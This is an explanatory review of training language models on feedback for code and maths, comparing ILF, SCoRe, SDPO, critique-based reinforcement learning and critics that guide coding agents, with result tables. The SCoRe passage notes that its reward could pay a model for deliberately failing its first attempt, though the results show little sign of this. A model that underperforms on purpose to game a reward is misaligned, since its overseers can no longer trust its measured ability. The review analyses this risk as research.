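Harder benchmarks would give strong models room to improve again. Hübotter and colleagues ran a baseline that resembles ILF but uses program output in place of human critiques. The model revised its answers with the output in its prompt, and they fine-tuned it on the revisions that passed. Qwen3-8B rose from 27.9% to 42.7% on LiveCodeBench. Its failures fell by 21%, proportionally more than CodeGen's did on MBPP, although Qwen3-8B is a far stronger model. GRPO reached 41.2% from pass/fail results alone, so the program output may have contributed little to the gain.

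A model can have plenty of room for improvement and still gain little. Both RefineCoder models failed more than 80% of LiveCodeBench problems before the critique rounds, yet they gained less than one point. They trained on general programming instructions, whereas Hübotter and colleagues trained on the same questions they later used for scoring. Training a strong model on critiques of its LiveCodeBench failures might therefore help it solve new problems of the same kind, but neither experiment tested that.

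## What happens with repeated rounds, longer programs and other ways of training on a critique?

After one round of ILF, a developer can collect the fine-tuned model's new failures and repeat the process. Chen and colleagues at New York University write that repeated rounds can "continuously improve the model", but they ran only one round for code. Their evidence on repetition comes from summarization, where further rounds helped but made the model forget some earlier critiques.

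A reviewer said the claim of continuous improvement was overstated without experiments to support it. In *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses*, the authors cited a small multi-round test on summaries and agreed that the question needed more thorough analysis. They kept the claim in the published conclusion and also called for more extensive experiments there.

### Repeated rounds

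In the summarisation version of ILF, developers split the source documents into several sets. In each round, the current model summarises a new set, people critique the summaries, a refiner rewrites them, and the developers fine-tune the model on the best rewrites. Several rounds could give better results than one round with the same total number of refinements, probably because later critiques address mistakes the model still makes.

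Repeated rounds may help less with code. In the main summarisation experiment, the first drafts came from an OpenAI model that customers weren't allowed to fine-tune. The critiques therefore described that model's mistakes rather than those of the model being fine-tuned. If later rounds corrected this mismatch, that could explain some of the gain. In the MBPP experiment, CodeGen wrote the failed programs itself from the start, so there was no such mismatch to correct.

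After too many rounds, the model began to forget earlier refinements because each round trained only on its own. The same experiments suggest that pooling the refinements from all rounds and fine-tuning once on the whole set can remedy this. *RefineCoder* does much the same for code, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on the updated data in each of its three rounds.

A second round on MBPP would face other problems. CodeGen left roughly 220 of the 664 training tasks unsolved, and the first round obtained training programs for 78 of those. New data would have to come mostly from the other 140 or so, which the annotators had skipped, the researchers had rejected or the refiner had failed to repair. Wrong programs that pass their tests would also be harder to remove, because once the model has learned to write one, the task counts as solved and nobody looks at it again.

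### Methods without a separate refiner

Later methods have the model revise or reassess its own work throughout training. SCoRe, introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), trains a model to correct itself without a critique. SDPO, the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues, uses program output. Song and colleagues use written critiques both to get better answers for the model to imitate and as text for it to predict. The table shows what each method uses in place of ILF's parts.

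| Method | Refiner | Test filter | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILF | A separate model that sees a critique | Keep only refinements that pass | Imitate the refinement |
| SCoRe | The model itself, told that there may be an error | Reward for passing, with a bonus for fixing an error | Reinforcement learning on both attempts |
| SDPO | None; the model reassesses its first attempt after seeing feedback | None; every attempt counts | Match the predictions made with feedback |
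| Song and colleagues, imitation | The model itself, after seeing a critique | Reward minus the average reward of first attempts | Imitate revisions, weighted by that difference |
| Song and colleagues, prediction | The model itself, after seeing a critique | Ordinary reward | Reinforcement learning, plus a loss for predicting the critique |

### Training a model to correct itself

In SCoRe, the model answers a question and then receives a standard instruction saying that there might be an error and asking for a correction if so. The instruction is the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so the model has to judge whether to change anything.

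Kumar and colleagues first tried ordinary fine-tuning on corrections. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer maths problems twice, and built one training set from the cases where it turned a wrong answer into a right one. For another, they paired wrong answers with separately written right ones. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave good work alone. The table gives accuracy on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems:

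| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Successful corrections and right–right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Wrong–right pairs and right–right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on one attempt | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

Fine-tuning mostly failed to teach the models to correct mistakes. One cause was that the models learned to change little or nothing. In the fifth row, for example, the second attempt never turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The other cause was a mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and the model's later mistakes. As training on the pairs went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own new answers.

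The mismatch also appeared in code. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP. Fine-tuning on pairs raised its success at repairing a fixed set of another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, and SCoRe did about as well, with 60.6%. But when the models corrected their own HumanEval programs, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second, while SCoRe's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

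ILF's final model can't learn to leave its answer unchanged, because its training examples don't include a first attempt. The refiner could still be affected by a mismatch between its training data and the mistakes it has to repair. Chen and colleagues trained it on 44 repairs of the original CodeGen's mistakes, and the model may make different ones after a round of ILF. A developer running several rounds should probably retrain the refiner too. *LeDex* improved repair with ordinary fine-tuning, but its models were given programs that had already failed, along with the test results, so they didn't have to identify which programs needed fixing.

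SCoRe uses two stages of reinforcement learning. The first rewards correct second attempts and penalises the model for changing its first attempts, which forces it to improve through correction. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of

$$\alpha\,(R_2 - R_1),$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If $\alpha$ is 2, fixing a wrong answer earns a bonus of 2 and spoiling a right one costs 2.

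As written, this reward gives a total of 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one but only 2 for two right answers, so the model could earn more by deliberately failing the first attempt. The results show little sign of this. First-attempt accuracy on MATH was 60.0% with or without the bonus. On HumanEval, it was 1.3 points lower than before training, a difference of two problems out of 164.

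Compared with reinforcement learning on single attempts, SCoRe was slightly worse on the first attempt but better after a correction. It may therefore help users who can generate several answers, but not those who want only one. With 32 answers per problem, majority voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points when all the answers were independent, and by 10.5 points when half were corrections of the other half. Kumar and colleagues compared SCoRe with single-attempt reinforcement learning only on maths, so we don't know whether the same holds for code.

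SCoRe also shows how hard correction is without a critique. Even after training, the model fixed only 14.5% of its wrong maths answers.

### Distilling predictions made with feedback

SDPO doesn't produce a refinement at all. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns with and without the feedback in its prompt. For task $t$, program $x$ and feedback $f$, a candidate token $v$ at position $i$ gets the score

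$$A_i(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid t, f, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid t, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}.$$

Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers it for those with negative scores.

In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, the task is to return all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `return list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model sees this feedback, it gives less probability to the `+ 1`. If the probability of the plus sign drops from 0.9 to 0.1, its score is about −2.2. If the probability of a closing bracket in the same place rises from 0.05 to 0.85, its score is about 2.8. Most other tokens score close to zero, so the update concentrates on the error. GRPO, which uses only the pass/fail result, gives every token in the program the same score.

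SDPO's lead over GRPO on LiveCodeBench (48.8% against 41.2%) looks like good evidence for training on text, but the text explains only part of it. Hübotter and colleagues varied what the model saw when it reassessed its attempts:

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Program output | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own correct programs, if it had any | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
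| Both, and the original attempt | 44.5% |

Program output alone did no better than GRPO, though these runs may have been slightly shorter. SDPO also beat GRPO on science questions and tool use, 70.2% to 66.6% on average, when the only added information was the model's own correct answers. So how SDPO assigns credit to individual tokens seems to matter as well as the text. Averaging the scores over each program, which removes the token-level detail, did worse than full SDPO but still better than GRPO.

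The last row of the table suggests a risk for ILF, whose refiner is always given the failed program. Hübotter and colleagues had the model write new programs from these prompts before training. With the original attempt in the prompt, 30% of the new programs produced the same output as that attempt, compared with 10% without it. Staying close to the first attempt is useful when it needs a small repair, but when its approach is wrong, the refiner may need to work without seeing it.

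Hübotter and colleagues' closest equivalent to ILF, fine-tuning on successful revisions, reached 42.7%. It needed twice as many generated programs as SDPO for the same number of training steps, because the model had to write each revision as well as the first attempt. It may have scored lower than SDPO because SDPO kept collecting new attempts, or because token-level scores are more useful than whole revisions. The use of a starting model that didn't improve to write all the revisions is a weaker explanation, because SDPO scored 48.8% in a run where the starting model did all the reassessing.

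In the same experiment, letting the reassessing model improve slowly along with the trained model raised the best score from 48.8% to about 50%. When the two models were always identical, the best score was only 36.1% and training eventually broke down. An ILF developer who updates the refiner between rounds might therefore do well to change it gradually, though nobody has tested this with a refiner that writes whole programs.

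Hübotter and colleagues also report less forgetting with SDPO. The average of four scores on unrelated tasks fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO, to 41.8 with GRPO and to 41.4 with fine-tuning on revisions. The differences are small, and fine-tuning on revisions did best of the three on instruction following.

SDPO can also repeat its updates on a single hard problem. Hübotter and colleagues chose LiveCodeBench questions on which 64 samples had less than a 3% chance of containing a solution, and updated the model after each failed attempt. SDPO needed a third as many attempts as independent sampling to reach the same chance of success. GRPO can't help here because it learns nothing until the first success.

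*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in methods of this kind. Their training objectives don't guarantee that the reward improves at every step, and scoring tokens one at a time can miss the later consequences of an early choice. For example, the data structure chosen at the start of a program may look harmless there but make the last line impossible to write correctly. The paper's alternative, DistIL, takes later consequences into account and averages its loss over the predictions made with feedback, much as ILF averages over refinements. The paper proves that DistIL improves steadily and reports strong results on science, coding and hard maths problems. Its argument assumes that the model does better on average with the feedback than without it, which a bad critique could violate.

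### Reinforcement learning with critiques

Song and colleagues' work is the closest to ILF because it uses written critiques. They trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques.

The imitation version subtracts the average reward of the first attempts from each revision's reward. Subtracting the revisions' own average is more common, but the model then learns nothing from a question when every revision succeeds. With eight revisions that each have a 90% chance of success, this happens 43% of the time. With the first attempts' average, the model keeps learning from good revisions until it can answer correctly without help.

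The prediction version trains the model on the critique itself. It adds the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(f \mid t, x_0)$$

to ordinary reinforcement learning, where $x_0$ is the first attempt and $f$ the critique. The prompt also asks the model to write a critique. Song and colleagues argue that this helps most when success is rare. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning needs on the order of 1,000 attempts for a reliable update, whereas every failed attempt comes with a critique to learn from. Their proof covers only a simplified model early in training.

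The table gives first-attempt accuracy. DAPO and DeepMath are the training sets for the maths runs:

| Task | Outcome reward only | Imitating revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

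The gains are very large on puzzles, where the training and test questions are of the same kind, and much smaller on maths, where they differ more. Song and colleagues didn't test code. Replacing the critiques with "Your previous answer was incorrect" also lowered the imitation version's scores, so the content of the critiques mattered. However, the critic was almost 30 times the size of the learner and may have given away parts of the solution. A critic no stronger than the learner would be a better test of what critiques add.

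Training a model to predict critiques could suit code because it doesn't require a successful refinement. In the MBPP experiment, a developer could have trained on all 128 critiques, including the 50 that led to no passing refinement. But the tests would no longer protect against bad critiques, and a model trained on InstructGPT's critiques would learn to praise broken code.

A model that can predict critiques can also criticise its own answers after training. Song and colleagues let theirs revise its answers up to five times. Its accuracy improved more than that of models trained only on rewards, but levelled off after a few rounds.

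### Longer programs and coding agents

One reviewer objected that the paper tested ILF only on two tasks with short outputs and so gave no evidence that the method would work on longer ones. MBPP programs are only a few lines long, and the summaries were limited to 48 tokens. *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses* replies that even models that accepted long inputs wrote short outputs, such as a GPT-4 model that could read 128,000 tokens but write only 4,000. It describes a plan to study longer outputs once more models could produce them.

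This was a weak reason to wait, because 4,000 tokens is enough for a program of several hundred lines. The published conclusion is more direct: "it remains to be seen" how ILF generalises to longer outputs.

Longer programs are harder to refine, even when the critique is good. ILF's refiner writes out the whole program again, including the parts that were already right. If it copies each line correctly 99.9% of the time, it will reproduce a five-line program without error 99.5% of the time, but a 500-line program only 61% of the time. Coding agents, which use commands to search a project, edit its files and run its tests, can avoid this by changing only the lines that need it.

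Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained small critics to guide such agents on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The critic reads the agent's work every five or ten steps. It checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command, and suggests what to do next without writing any code. The agents' weights never change, so the benefit disappears when the critic is removed, whereas ILF's final model works without a critic.

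The researchers trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. They didn't check whether the agent went on to solve the task, so this stage has no equivalent of ILF's test filter. After this training, 29% of a sample of the student's critiques were both correct and specific, compared with 67% of the teacher's. The researchers then trained the smaller critic in a second stage. It wrote ten critiques at a time, Claude chose the best and the worst, and training made the best more probable relative to the worst.

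The table shows the share of issues each agent resolved. The trained 4B critic had both stages of training and the 8B critic only the first:

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Trained 8B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
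| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

These scores are somewhat too high because Gandhi and colleagues report the better of the two critique intervals for each combination. Some of the improvement also came from getting agents to finish. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in only 36% of its runs without a critic and in 83% with the 8B critic, which also reminded it when it was running out of steps. But the trained critics did more than get agents to finish, since o3-mini almost always submitted a solution even without one and still gained about 10 points.

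It's less clear how far the critics' skill carries over to other projects. The training issues were different from the test issues but came from the same projects. On 300 issues in other programming languages, the 8B critic raised the scores of two agents by 2 points each, or six issues. (The paper's introduction gives larger gains, of 2.6 to 3.6 points, which don't match its results table.)

The experiment with Claude as the critic is more informative about critiques in general. Qwen3-32B resolved 40.6% of the issues when Claude could suggest exact code and 26.8% when it could give only general guidance, which was still three times its score without a critic. Gandhi and colleagues checked 50 issues for copying. At least 30% of the final code came directly from the critic in 23 cases with exact suggestions and in one with general guidance. So a stronger critic can help a great deal without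 dictating the code, but when it can suggest exact code, much of the apparent benefit of its critiques comes from copying.

Guided runs could also provide training data. Qwen3-32B would solve about 44 of 500 issues alone and about 134 with Claude's general guidance. A developer could fine-tune the agent on the solutions that pass the tests, perhaps limiting unnecessary edits as PreciseCoder does. Gandhi and colleagues didn't try this. ExecCritic's repair model did learn from work on whole projects, but its feedback came from generated tests instead of critiques.

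Applying ILF to agents raises a problem that doesn't arise with five-line programs. ILF can delete the critique from its training examples because the refinement makes sense as an answer to the task without it. In an agent's run, the critique may be the only reason for a sudden change of plan halfway through. Deleting it would train the agent on a change with no visible cause, but keeping it may teach the agent to wait for advice that it won't get in use. Training only on the final code change avoids both problems but leaves out the searching and testing that led to it.
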